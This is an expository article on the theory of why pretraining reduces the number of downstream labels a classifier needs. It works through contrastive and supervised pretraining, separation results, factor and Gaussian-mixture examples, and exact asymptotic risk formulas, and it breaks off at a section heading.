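# Provable benefits of pretraining for downstream classification

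## What it means for pretraining to save labels

Pretraining means training a neural network on other data before training it on the task of interest. People do it because labels for that task are often expensive (a radiologist has to read every scan), while unlabelled images, or images labelled for another purpose, are plentiful. In practice, a pretrained network usually needs far fewer labels. Theorists try to prove this for classification and to determine which assumptions about the data it requires, how many labels are saved, and which part of training produces the saving.

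### Two stages and two datasets

Theorists split the network into an *encoder* and a *head*. The encoder turns an input of $d$ numbers into a *representation* of $r$ numbers. The head is a small predictor, often linear, that turns the representation into a class. The encoder first trains on $N$ pretraining examples. The *downstream task* then supplies $n$ labelled examples, with $n$ usually much smaller than $N$. *Training from scratch* skips pretraining and trains the whole network from random weights on only the $n$ labelled examples.

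Pretrained encoders are commonly used in two ways. *Linear probing* freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head, so the $n$ labels are used to fit about $r$ weights per class instead of millions. *Fine-tuning* trains the encoder's weights as well. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reports both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A linear head on the frozen encoder picked the right class 76.5% of the time, which matched a standard network trained with labels throughout. This accuracy measures the quality of the representation, whereas the fine-tuning experiment tests the saving in labels. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, around 13 images per class, the fine-tuned network had the right class among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time.

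The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh input, and its *excess risk* is its risk minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose two classes overlap so that even the best rule gets 4% of inputs wrong. If a network trained from scratch on 1,000 labels gets 9% wrong, its excess risk is 0.05. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples a method needs to reach a given error, and *label complexity* counts only the downstream labels. If a pretrained network reaches 9% error with 100 labels, the label complexity at an excess risk of 0.05 is 1,000 from scratch and 100 after pretraining. The ratio may well be different at a stricter target, so a claimed saving means little without the error level at which it holds.

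*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits excess risk into approximation error (no network in the class fits the target well), statistical error (a finite sample misrepresents the population) and optimisation error (training stops short of the best fit to the sample). Pretraining can lower statistical error by leaving less for the labels to determine, and optimisation error by starting gradient descent from a better point. But a frozen encoder that discards information the downstream task needs adds approximation error that no number of labels will remove.

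### Contrastive and supervised pretraining

Contrastive pretraining needs no class labels. It starts from an *augmentation*, a random change such as cropping or recolouring that ought to leave an image's class alone. Two augmentations of one image form a *positive pair*, and training pulls their representations together while pushing other pairs apart. In SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, each training step takes a batch of $B$ images and augments each one twice, which gives $2B$ inputs. The encoder computes a representation for each input, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps it to a vector $z$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

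$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. In words: give every other input in the batch a probability of being $i$'s partner that grows exponentially with its similarity to $i$, and charge the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the true partner. Take $B=2$ and $\tau=0.5$, with similarity 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to each of the two remaining inputs. The true partner gets probability 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. The loss falls as the partner moves closer or the others move away. After pretraining, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

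Supervised pretraining trains an encoder and a temporary head to predict labels from other tasks or other classes, then keeps only the encoder. For example, someone might pretrain on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and then fit a new head to a few hundred medical scans. Theoretical work on supervised pretraining is older than work on contrastive pretraining. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, trace it to Baxter, who in 2000 proved generalisation bounds for many tasks that share one representation. Supervised pretraining uses labels, possibly a great many, but label complexity doesn't count them because they belong to other tasks.

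### Why the encoder has to move

All of this assumes that pretraining changes the encoder in a useful way. For a while, the best-understood theory of neural networks described networks in which pretraining makes no such change.

That theory covers the *kernel regime*, where a network's weights and learning rate are scaled as in the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for analysing very wide networks. Yang and Hu (2020) show in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that if the last hidden layer has width $m$, any fixed number of training steps moves each coordinate of the representation by order $1/\sqrt{m}$. At a width of one million, that is about a thousandth of the coordinate's size. The output still changes, because it sums $m$ of these small movements, each weighted by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the total is of ordinary size. But in the limit of infinite width, the inner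 products between representations of different inputs stay the same as at random initialization. A linear head fitted to a frozen encoder depends on the representations only through those inner products, so linear probing gives the same result with or without pretraining.

Yang and Hu prove that in this limit a pretrained start is no better than a random one, even when the whole network is fine-tuned, unless the downstream task keeps the pretrained head. They also prove that for every scaling they consider, except those that blow up or never change the output, either the representation moves in the limit or training follows the kernel equations, but not both. In their picture of word embeddings for American cities and states, the kernel-regime embeddings look random, while those from a scaling that lets features move fall into two groups.

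These statements concern the infinite-width limit, and networks of ordinary width do learn features. The result rules out the kernel regime as an explanation of pretraining. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the input that a neuron or representation responds to, and *feature learning theory* tracks, step by step, which features the weights learn under gradient descent. Theorems about pretraining by gradient descent need some version of this theory. For example, *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) keeps the infinite width but uses a scaling under which features change during both the first and second tasks. Outside pretraining, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) proves that a gradient-trained two-layer network can learn a class of functions for which linear predictors would need exponentially many fixed features.

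### From regularisation to guarantees

Researchers were studying why pretraining helps before SimCLR. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues ran extensive simulations on the deep networks of the day, varying depth, capacity and the number of training examples. Their evidence favoured the view that pretraining acts as a regulariser, steering learning towards minima that generalise better from the same training set. The conference version of the paper credits the competing idea, that pretraining makes optimisation easier, to Bengio and colleagues in 2007.

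The first exact mathematical results on pretraining were about optimisation. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations of deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, and found conditions under which unsupervised pretraining speeds up learning. This can shorten training without saving labels, since a network that converges in a tenth of the steps may still need just as many labelled examples.

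Guarantees about downstream error appeared between 2019 and 2021, beginning with an analysis of contrastive learning by Arora, Saunshi and colleagues, which assumes that the positive pairs come from hidden classes. Ge and colleagues reviewed this literature and pointed out that many of the results do not prove that pretraining needs fewer labels than plain supervised learning. They named two exceptions from 2021, one by Lee and colleagues and one by HaoChen and colleagues. Each applies to a specific method and relies on specific assumptions about the data.

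### Three kinds of claim

That complaint suggests a way of sorting the theorems. A paper on the benefits of pretraining may prove any of the following:

- (a) a *transfer bound*: if the pretraining loss is low, the downstream loss is low too;
- (b) a *comparison of upper bounds*: the best error guarantee the authors can prove with pretraining is smaller than the best one they can prove without it;
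- (c) a *separation*: with $n$ labels, training from scratch provably fails and pretraining provably succeeds.

A transfer bound relates the pretraining loss to the downstream classification error, but it does not compare pretraining with training from scratch. The bound could therefore hold even on a task that a randomly initialised network would learn from the same few labels.

A comparison of upper bounds does consider training from scratch, but only through an upper bound on its error. Suppose the theory guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.30 from scratch and at most 0.10 with pretraining. The true values could be 0.05 from scratch and 0.08 with pretraining. A loose bound for training from scratch can produce the same gap as a real disadvantage. The main theorem of Ge and colleagues supports this kind of comparison. In their bound, the error from learning the encoder depends on the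 number of pretraining examples, $N$, and they compare this bound with the standard one for learning everything from $n$ labels. They describe the result as rigorously showing the benefit of pretraining, but comparing two upper bounds cannot establish that.

One remedy is to compute the errors exactly. Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, observe that much of the existing theory consists of sufficient conditions and upper bounds. They derive the limiting excess risk as $N$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio, and the ratio above which pretraining beats a particular method that uses only downstream data. Their downstream task is linear regression, so the result does not carry over directly to classification. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, ask instead whether better pretrained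 models need fewer downstream labels than worse ones.

Proving that pretraining has an advantage over training from scratch requires a separation, which consists of an upper bound for the pretrained network and a lower bound for the network trained from scratch. The lower bound is usually harder to prove. *Understanding the Benefits of SimCLR Pre-Training in Two-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Cao, 2024) proves a separation using a data model for which training from scratch was already known to fail. Each input has two patches, one holding a fixed signal vector whose sign is the class and the other holding random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had shown that a network trained from scratch on $n$ labelled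 inputs reaches low test loss when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is large enough, where $q>2$ is the power to which each neuron raises its positive input. Below nearly the same threshold, the network memorises noise and its test loss stays at a constant level. After SimCLR pretraining on $N$ unlabelled inputs, with $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ large enough, the number of labels needed hardly depends on the SNR. With $q=3$, an SNR of 0.1, and constants and logarithms ignored, training from scratch needs about 1,000 labels, while a network pretrained on 100 unlabelled inputs needs only a handful.

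### Fails for whom?

In a separation, "fails" always refers to some class of learners, which here is the narrow class of two-layer networks with this unusual activation, trained by gradient descent. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied nearly the same data with the ordinary ReLU, which leaves positive inputs as they are. Their network, trained from scratch, succeeds once $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ passes a constant. Zhang and Cao's theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $N^4$, which is $10^8$ in the example above, and at that dimension $d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ is already 10,000. So, again up to constants and logarithms, the ReLU network needs only a handful of labels without pretraining. The separation is correct as stated, but it does not hold when the activation is changed to ReLU.

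Something similar happens with single-index models, where the label depends on the input through one unknown direction. Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, prove that a pretrained start lowers the label count by a power of $d$ for online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once. But other methods can also need fewer labels than online gradient descent from a random start, without a separate pretraining stage. For one family of these problems, online gradient descent from a random start needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples, where $k$ measures how hard the link between direction and label makes it to find the direction. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, run the same algorithm on a smoothed version of the loss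 and need only about $d^{k/2}$. With $k=3$ and $d=10{,}000$, that is a million examples instead of a hundred million. When the inputs vary more in one direction than in the rest, correcting the gradient for their covariance can cut the requirement from roughly $d^3$ to nearly $d$, according to *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023).

Classical results give little hope that purely unlabelled data can produce a separation that holds against every possible learner. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál concluded that unlabelled examples cannot reduce the number of labels needed to guarantee learning without very strong assumptions about how labels relate to inputs. They also proved that, for simple classes of rules on the real line and smooth input distributions, even full knowledge of the distribution saves at most a constant factor, such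 as 2. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) collects three exceptions, in which a learner with unlabelled data succeeds and no purely supervised learner can. In these set-ups, the class of rules is too rich for labels alone to single one out, but unlabelled data shrink it to a learnable size.

Contrastive pretraining uses more information than unlabelled inputs alone provide, because each positive pair also shows that two inputs belong together. In Zhang and Cao's model, the augmented partner is a fresh draw from the same class, including its noise, so the learner can tell from each pair that two independent inputs share a label, but not which label. The learner in the 2008 results doesn't get this information.

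## How pretraining divides the cost of learning between two datasets

Pretraining learns the encoder, usually by far the larger part of the network, from the $N$ unlabelled inputs, so only the head has to be learned from the $n$ labels. Ge and colleagues formalized this idea in a theorem that covers several kinds of pretraining.

### Fitting the encoder, then the head

The theorem assumes that a hidden variable $z$ lies behind every input $x$, and that the label $y$ depends on $x$ only through $z$. Suppose $x$ is a photograph of an animal, $z$ is its species and $y$ is whether it lays eggs. Anyone who knows the species learns nothing more about egg-laying from the photograph. The encoder is then a model of how photographs and species go together, and the head is a model of which species lay eggs. Training has two steps:

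1. Choose the encoder that makes the $N$ unlabelled inputs most probable (maximum likelihood).
2. Freeze it, and choose the head with the lowest average loss on the $n$ labelled examples (empirical risk minimisation).

Linear probing is a special case. Ge and colleagues point out in the 2024 conference version that if $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$ plus noise, the best prediction under squared loss applies the same weights to the expected value of $z$ given $x$. A deep network can compute that expected value, and the linear head supplies the weights. Step 2 has to minimise the loss, because using maximum likelihood there too can fail in the worst case.

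Leaving out constants and logarithms, the result is

$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{enc}}}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{head}}}{n}},\qquad\text{against}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{both}}}{n}}\quad\text{from scratch.}$$

Each $C$ measures the complexity of a class of candidates. It is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely, and in the examples below it is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. Pretraining has the better bound when $N$ is much larger than $n$ and the encoder accounts for most of the complexity.

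The proof first shows that maximum likelihood gives an accurate model of the inputs. It replaces the infinitely many candidate encoders with a finite list of approximations, one close to each candidate, and $C_{\text{enc}}$ is the logarithm of the list's length. An approximation far from the true distribution has an exponentially small chance of assigning the sample a higher probability than the true distribution does. When $N$ is large compared with $C_{\text{enc}}$, the sum of these chances over the whole list is still small. The maximum likelihood encoder assigns the sample at least as high a probability as the true distribution does, so it must be close to the true distribution. The distance is about $\sqrt{C_{\text{enc}}/N}$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

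The theorem needs an extra assumption, the *informative condition*, because an accurate model of $x$ does not guarantee an accurate model of $z$. Under this condition, an error of $\eta$ in the distribution of inputs becomes an error of at most $\kappa\eta$ in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, provided the head is well chosen. If the loss never exceeds $L$, the excess risk of that head is at most $4L\kappa\eta$.

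The learner then uses the labelled data to find a head about that good. Because this data is independent of the unlabelled data, the proof can treat the encoder as fixed and only has to control the gap between training loss and expected loss across the heads on that one encoder. This adds a term of $\sqrt{C_{\text{head}}/n}$ to the error bound. Training from scratch searches over encoders and heads together, so the same argument gives a term of $\sqrt{C_{\text{both}}/n}$ instead.

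### What the unlabelled inputs have to reveal

Ge and colleagues give an example in which unlabelled data are useless. Let $x$ be standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions and let $z = Ax$ for an unknown matrix $A$. The distribution of $x$ does not depend on $A$, so even infinitely many unlabelled inputs carry no information about $A$, and the learner must rely entirely on labelled data.

The informative condition rules such cases out. Write $P_\phi$ for the distribution under a candidate encoder $\phi$ and $P_*$ for the true one. The condition holds with constant $\kappa$ if every candidate $\phi$ has some permitted transformation $T$ with

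$$d_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{T\phi}(x,z),\,P_*(x,z)\big)\;\le\;\kappa\; d_{\text{TV}}\big(P_\phi(x),\,P_*(x)\big).$$

This condition means that a candidate that models the inputs nearly correctly must also model the link between inputs and hidden variables nearly correctly, up to $T$. In the Gaussian example, two different matrices give a distance of zero on the right side and a positive distance on the left, so no finite $\kappa$ satisfies the condition.

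The condition allows for a transformation because unlabelled data cannot settle some questions. It permits exactly those transformations that a change of head can undo. For example, a learner may sort photographs perfectly into ten species without knowing which one the textbook calls species 3, because renumbering the species leaves the distribution of photographs unchanged. This does no harm, since the head can attach "lays eggs" to whatever number the species received. Similarly, when $z$ is a Gaussian vector, rotating it leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and rotating the head's weights to match restores every prediction.

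Ge and colleagues describe the condition as necessary, but their counterexample shows only that some condition is, and they prove the same bound under a weaker version. That version requires only that each candidate encoder have a head that approximates the joint distribution of inputs and labels. They use it for a contrastive example with pairs of independent inputs labeled similar or dissimilar, where the probability of "similar" rises with the inner product of the two representations. In this example $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the representation varies in the direction in which it varies least. The representations have length at most 1, so $\lambda$ is at most $1/r$ and $\kappa$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{r}$. A representation with 100 entries may therefore need a hundred times as many pairs as the complexity term alone would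 imply.

Whether the theorem gives a useful guarantee depends on $\kappa$, which Ge and colleagues work out only for simple models. They also assume that the unlabelled and labelled inputs come from the same distribution, which is often untrue in practice. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining* that existing theory does not adequately address pretraining and fine-tuning stages that differ in data or task.

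### A few hidden factors

The clearest worked example is a *factor model*, a standard tool in finance and computational biology. A vector $z$ of $r$ hidden factors generates a much longer input $x = Bz + \text{noise}$, and the downstream label is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, $y=\beta\cdot z+\text{noise}$. Pretraining estimates $B$ from how the entries of $x$ vary together. The example shows how the burden of learning is split between the two datasets, though its downstream task is regression, so it does not directly address classification.

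The general theorem does badly here. Its label term is $\sqrt{r/n}$, whereas ordinary linear regression of $y$ on all $d$ inputs, with no pretraining, has an excess risk of about $d/n$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 10$, the pretraining bound is the larger of the two once $n$ passes 100,000, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Square-root rates are simply too slow for squared loss. Ge and colleagues therefore did a finer analysis of this model and obtained

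$$\frac{d}{N}+\frac{r}{n}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{d}{n}.$$

With a million unlabelled inputs and 10,000 labels, that is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 after pretraining and 0.1 without it.

These figures leave out some large multipliers. Let $D$ bound the size of both $B$ and $\beta$, and let $s$ be the smallest singular value of $B$, which measures how strongly the weakest factor shows up in the inputs. The full bound multiplies $d/N$ by $(D^2+1)^6(D^4+s^{-4})$. At $D=2$ and $s=1$ this multiplier is about 266,000, which raises the 0.001 to 266. We can't tell from an upper bound alone whether pretraining is that fragile or the bound is loose.

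### Ten clusters in a thousand dimensions

The classification example uses a *Gaussian mixture*. Each input belongs to one of $K$ equally likely clusters and equals that cluster's centre plus standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. The downstream label is binary. Every cluster has its own correct label, which appears with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so there are $2^K$ possible heads. Pretraining has to estimate $K$ centres of $d$ coordinates each. Given $N$ of order at least $dK^3$, the theorem yields

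$$\sqrt{\frac{dK}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{dK}{n}}.$$

With $d=1{,}000$, $K=10$, $N$ = 10 million and $n=1{,}000$, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the pretraining term is 0.03 and the label term is 0.10, so the excess risk is at most about 0.13. The bound for learning from scratch is 3.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering that bound to 0.13 would take about 577,000 labels.

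The figure of 0.13 leaves out the proof's constants. The proof has a factor of $12\kappa L$ in front of the pretraining term, with $\kappa=500$ and $L=1$, and the logarithm it needs is about 31. With these included, the pretraining term is roughly 1,500 at 10 million unlabelled inputs and drops below 1 only at around 33 trillion. The 0.13 therefore illustrates how the bound scales, but isn't a guarantee for these particular numbers.

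### Could the labels have managed alone?

The theorem also assumes that any two cluster centres are at least $100\sqrt{d\log K}$ apart. With $d=1{,}000$ and $K=10$, this minimum is about 4,800, while two inputs from the same cluster are typically $\sqrt{2d}\approx 45$ apart, so the clusters are easy to tell apart without pretraining.

The proof of Ge and colleagues contains what is needed to analyse a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest labelled example. With distance measured in units of $\sqrt{d\log K}$, all but a fraction $2/K^4$ of inputs lie within 8 units of their cluster's centre. Two such inputs are at most 16 units apart if they share a cluster and at least 84 apart if they don't. Among such inputs, the nearest labelled example therefore comes from the right cluster whenever the labelled set contains any example from that cluster.

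If the labels have no noise, the rule needs one labelled example per cluster, which takes roughly $K\log K$ random draws, or 23 here (the exact average is 29). With 100 labels, the chance that a new input belongs to a cluster with no label is $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003. If some labels are wrong, copying a single neighbour's label can copy a mistake, but a majority vote among the labelled points in the same cluster fixes this. The number of labels needed then rises by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, or 1.6 when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

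Pretraining can hardly improve on this. Even a learner who knew all ten centres exactly would have to guess in any cluster without a labelled example, so it too needs about $K\log K$ labels to get every cluster right. Pretraining therefore saves almost no labels over nearest neighbours, although comparing the two upper bounds suggests that it divides the number by $d$, a factor of 1,000. The method behind the from-scratch bound searches over all mixtures for one that fits the labels. It might do badly with 100 labels, because many mixtures fit so few points and it could pick a poor one. But Ge and colleagues prove no lower bound for that method, and a learner with labels alone doesn't have to use it.

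A real advantage from pretraining is more plausible when the clusters are much closer together. The squared distance between two inputs from the same cluster averages $2d = 2{,}000$ and fluctuates by about 90. If two centres are only 6 apart, the squared distance between inputs from different clusters is on average only 36 larger. This difference is smaller than the fluctuation, so nearest neighbours become unreliable. But someone who knew the ten centres could still assign about 99% of inputs to the right cluster, so unlabelled data could help a lot if there are enough to find the centres. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires a separation 800 times larger.

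### An exact limit

The limiting excess risk of Tinati and Tu avoids the problem of loose bounds. As both datasets grow, the dimensions stay fixed and $N/n$ tends to a constant $\alpha$. The pretraining loss can be almost any smooth loss. The head is a least-squares fit to labels whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$. In the regular case, $n$ times the excess risk converges to

$$\sigma^2 r\;+\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\big\|\mathcal{L}(Z)\big\|^2 .$$

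The term $\sigma^2 r$ comes from fitting $r$ coefficients by least squares, as it would if the representation were already known. If some features are redundant, $r$ is the number of independent ones. The rest comes from learning the encoder from a finite sample. $Z$ is the pretrained encoder's error multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, and it is Gaussian in the limit. $\mathcal{L}$ maps a small encoder error to the part of the target function that no linear head on the slightly wrong representation can reproduce. Dividing everything by $n$ gives an excess risk of about $\sigma^2 r/n$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/N$. This is the same split as before, but with exact coefficients.

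The derivation starts from an identity that holds at any sample size and splits the excess risk into three terms. These are the error of the representation, the variance from noisy labels, and a term that arises because the $n$ labelled inputs only approximate the input distribution. The third term shrinks faster than $1/n$ and does not appear in the limit.

Contrastive losses such as SimCLR's compare representations through their inner products, which don't change when every representation is rotated in the same way. A whole family of weights is therefore equally good, so the standard theory, which needs a single best value for the weights to converge to, doesn't directly apply. Tinati and Tu replace the weights with a *descriptor*, a quantity that is the same for all weights in one such family and different for nearby families. For a linear encoder $x\mapsto Ax$, the matrix $A^\top A$ is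 a descriptor. The descriptors form a curved surface, and a version of the central limit theorem for curved spaces gives the distribution of the pretraining error on it.

The head must also work equally well whichever member of the family pretraining finds. Ge and colleagues ensure this by letting the head undo the transformation. Tinati and Tu require each symmetry to act on the features as a rotation or reflection. When many sets of weights fit the labels equally well, least squares conventionally returns the shortest one. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so the final predictions are the same for every member.

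### When pretraining starts to win

Tinati and Tu compare the limit with a learner that fits the encoder and the head together, by least squares, on the $n$ labelled examples. Let $d_{\text{base}}$ be the number of independent directions in which its predictions can change when both parts are free to move. Its scaled excess risk tends to $\sigma^2 d_{\text{base}}$. Pretraining has the lower average risk once $N/n$ exceeds

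$$\alpha_0=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathcal{L}(Z)\|^2}{\sigma^2\,(d_{\text{base}}-r)} .$$

The statement about averages relies on a technical condition, assumed without proof, that keeps rare, very bad samples from dominating the average. If $d_{\text{base}}$ equals $r$, pretraining only changes the coordinates, and the labels still have to determine everything they would without it.

As an example, take the factor model with $d=1{,}000$ and $r=10$. Let every factor have strength 1 (all singular values of $B$ equal 1), let $\beta$ have length 1, and give the label a noise variance of one half. The factors can't be recovered exactly from the inputs, which adds another half, so $\sigma^2=1$. The pretraining term averages $\tfrac12(d-r)=495$, while $d_{\text{base}}-r$ is 990. The threshold is therefore $\alpha_0=\tfrac12$, so pretraining does better when there are more than half as many unlabelled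 inputs as labels. With 100,000 labels, the limiting formula gives the following.

| Unlabelled inputs $N$ | Excess risk with pretraining | Excess risk from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 million | 0.00060 | 0.0100 |
| 10 million | 0.00015 | 0.0100 |
| 100 million | 0.000105 | 0.0100 |

The returns from more pretraining data diminish quickly. Going from 50,000 to a million unlabelled inputs divides the excess risk by about 17, while the last 90 million remove less than a third of the remaining excess risk. No amount of pretraining data reduces it below $\sigma^2r/n=0.0001$, and only more labels can reduce it further.

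The from-scratch column contains an exact value for one method, so this comparison is firmer than one between two upper bounds. But the method is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the information about the factors in its own inputs. A learner with the same 100,000 labelled examples could discard the labels on 90,000 of them, pretrain on those inputs, and fit the head to the remaining 10,000. The formula gives this learner an excess risk of $10/10{,}000+495/90{,}000$, or about 0.0065, which beats 0.0100 without any extra data. So the threshold of one half marks where pretraining overtakes this one method, and better use of the labelled set would move it. Pretraining on 10 million unlabelled inputs still has a large advantage over the stronger baseline, with an excess risk of 0.00015 against 0.0065.

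### How loose the earlier bounds were

In the factor model just described, $D=s=1$, and the bound of Ge and colleagues multiplies $d/N$ by 128 times an unspecified constant, whereas the exact coefficient is about one half. With the weakest factor held at strength 1, their coefficient grows like $D^{16}$, while the exact one grows no faster than $D^2$. The 266 that appeared at $D=2$ therefore came almost entirely from looseness in the proof.

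Tinati and Tu find a smaller gap for a linear encoder with a contrastive loss. In a simple example where the useful directions gradually weaken, the pretraining term scales as $r^2(d-r)/N$. A 2023 bound by Cabannes and colleagues has $r^3$ in place of $r^2$. At $r=10$, someone relying on the older bound would collect ten times as much unlabelled data as the task requires.

They also analyse a Gaussian mixture with a downstream regression task instead of classification. The pretraining term has no closed form in this case, so they estimated it by simulation. It grew with the number of clusters at a decreasing rate, rose slowly with $d$, and fell rapidly as the centres moved apart. The last trend is consistent with the nearest-neighbour calculation, since widely separated clusters are easy to learn with any method. In a separate simulation with four clusters in 20 dimensions and twice as many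 unlabelled inputs as labels, the excess risk approached the predicted distribution as $n$ grew.

The theory allows the pretraining and downstream inputs to have different distributions, as long as the encoder that pretraining converges to can express the downstream target exactly. It therefore doesn't cover encoders that discard information the task needs. It also doesn't cover the case of very few labels, because $n$ goes to infinity while $r$ stays fixed.

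Tinati and Tu say the symmetry argument is the main obstacle to extending the theory beyond linear regression, because it relies on a property of least squares that other ways of fitting a head may lack. Classification error may also scale differently. In the ten-cluster example without label noise, the chance of encountering an unlabeled cluster falls exponentially with $n$. The product of $n$ and this chance therefore still goes to zero, so its limit would be the same with or without pretraining.

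## What contrastive pretraining needs from the data and the augmentations

A contrastive loss uses no class labels. SimCLR pulls together the representations of two crops of the same photograph, and it isn't obvious why this should also give similar representations to photographs of two different dogs. A linear head needs some similarity of this kind to learn "dog" from a few labels. To explain it, theorists assume some link between positive pairs and classes, much as Ge and colleagues assumed a link between inputs and hidden variables in their informative condition. Theorists have gradually weakened the assumption about positive pairs since 2019.

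### Pairs from a hidden class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, make a very strong assumption about the data. A positive pair consists of two examples drawn independently from the same randomly chosen hidden class, such as two photographs of dogs. A negative is a single example from a class chosen by a new random draw. The downstream task is to distinguish two of these hidden classes.

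With one negative $x^-$ per positive pair $(x, x^+)$, the contrastive loss is the average of $\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)$, where $f$ is the encoder and $\ell(v)=\max(0,1-v)$ is the hinge loss. For the downstream task, Arora and colleagues use a *mean classifier*, which stores the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class and picks the class whose average has the larger inner product with $f(x)$. Its loss on classes $c$ and $c'$ is the average of $\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_{c'})\big)$.

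The two losses differ only in that one has individual partners where the other has class averages. Because $\ell$ is convex, putting in the averages can only lower the loss (Jensen's inequality). If the negative happens to come from the same class as the positive pair, the averages cancel and leave $\ell(0)=1$. Let $p$ be the probability of such a collision. Then

$$L_{\text{mean}}\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{con}}-p}{1-p},$$

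where $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the mean classifier's loss averaged over pairs of classes. With ten equally likely classes, $p=0.1$, and a contrastive loss of 0.28 gives a downstream loss of at most 0.2. A wrong answer costs at least 1 under the hinge loss, so the mean classifier gets at most 20% of inputs wrong on an average pair of classes. Learning from $N$ pretraining examples adds a term that vanishes as $N$ grows.

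This transfer bound helps only if some encoder achieves a low contrastive loss. Arora and colleagues give small examples in which an encoder that classifies well has a high contrastive loss. For example, an encoder might place one class at $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ and the other at $(-1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$. The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, and the mean classifier has zero loss. But the two members of a positive pair often differ in the second coordinate, which raises the contrastive loss to 4.75. An encoder that maps every input to $(0,0)$ has a contrastive loss of only 1, so minimizing the contrastive loss would favor it. To rule this out, Arora and colleagues prove a further bound with a penalty for spread within each class. The penalty's coefficient is small when there are many classes and grows with the number of negatives.

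Arora and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, with each article as a class. On pairs of photograph classes, the mean classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy, and 90.6% when each mean was computed from only five labelled examples. The corresponding network trained with labels throughout averaged 95.9%. With a tenth of the labels, the contrastive encoder beat a network trained on those labels alone by about 5 percentage points on pairs of classes. However, to match their assumption, Arora and colleagues drew both images in each positive pair from the same labelled class. The contrastive encoder therefore received class information from the whole training set, so the 5-point gain doesn't measure how much unlabelled photographs would have helped.

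The growing penalty for negatives also sits badly with SimCLR, which works well with thousands of them. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, removed it. They keep the independence assumption but use InfoNCE, a loss very close to SimCLR's, and representations of length 1. With $M$ negatives, and both losses rescaled to allow for the number of terms in their sums, they prove

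$$L_{\text{con}}-\tfrac12 V-\frac{e}{\sqrt M}\;\le\;L_{\text{class}}\;\le\;L_{\text{con}}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the mean classifier's cross-entropy, $V$ is the variance of representations within a class, and $e\approx2.718$. The negatives act as a random sample for estimating an average over all the class means, and the estimate improves with more negatives even if some share the input's class. At $M=4{,}096$ the error term is 0.04.

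A close match between two losses doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. Inner products between vectors of length at most 1 lie between −1 and 1, and this version of the loss has no temperature to scale them. With ten classes, the correct class can't get a probability above 0.45, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.80 even when every prediction is right. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the usual bound on the error rate, which divides the average cross-entropy by $\log 2$, is above 100%.

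### Reconstructing a hidden part

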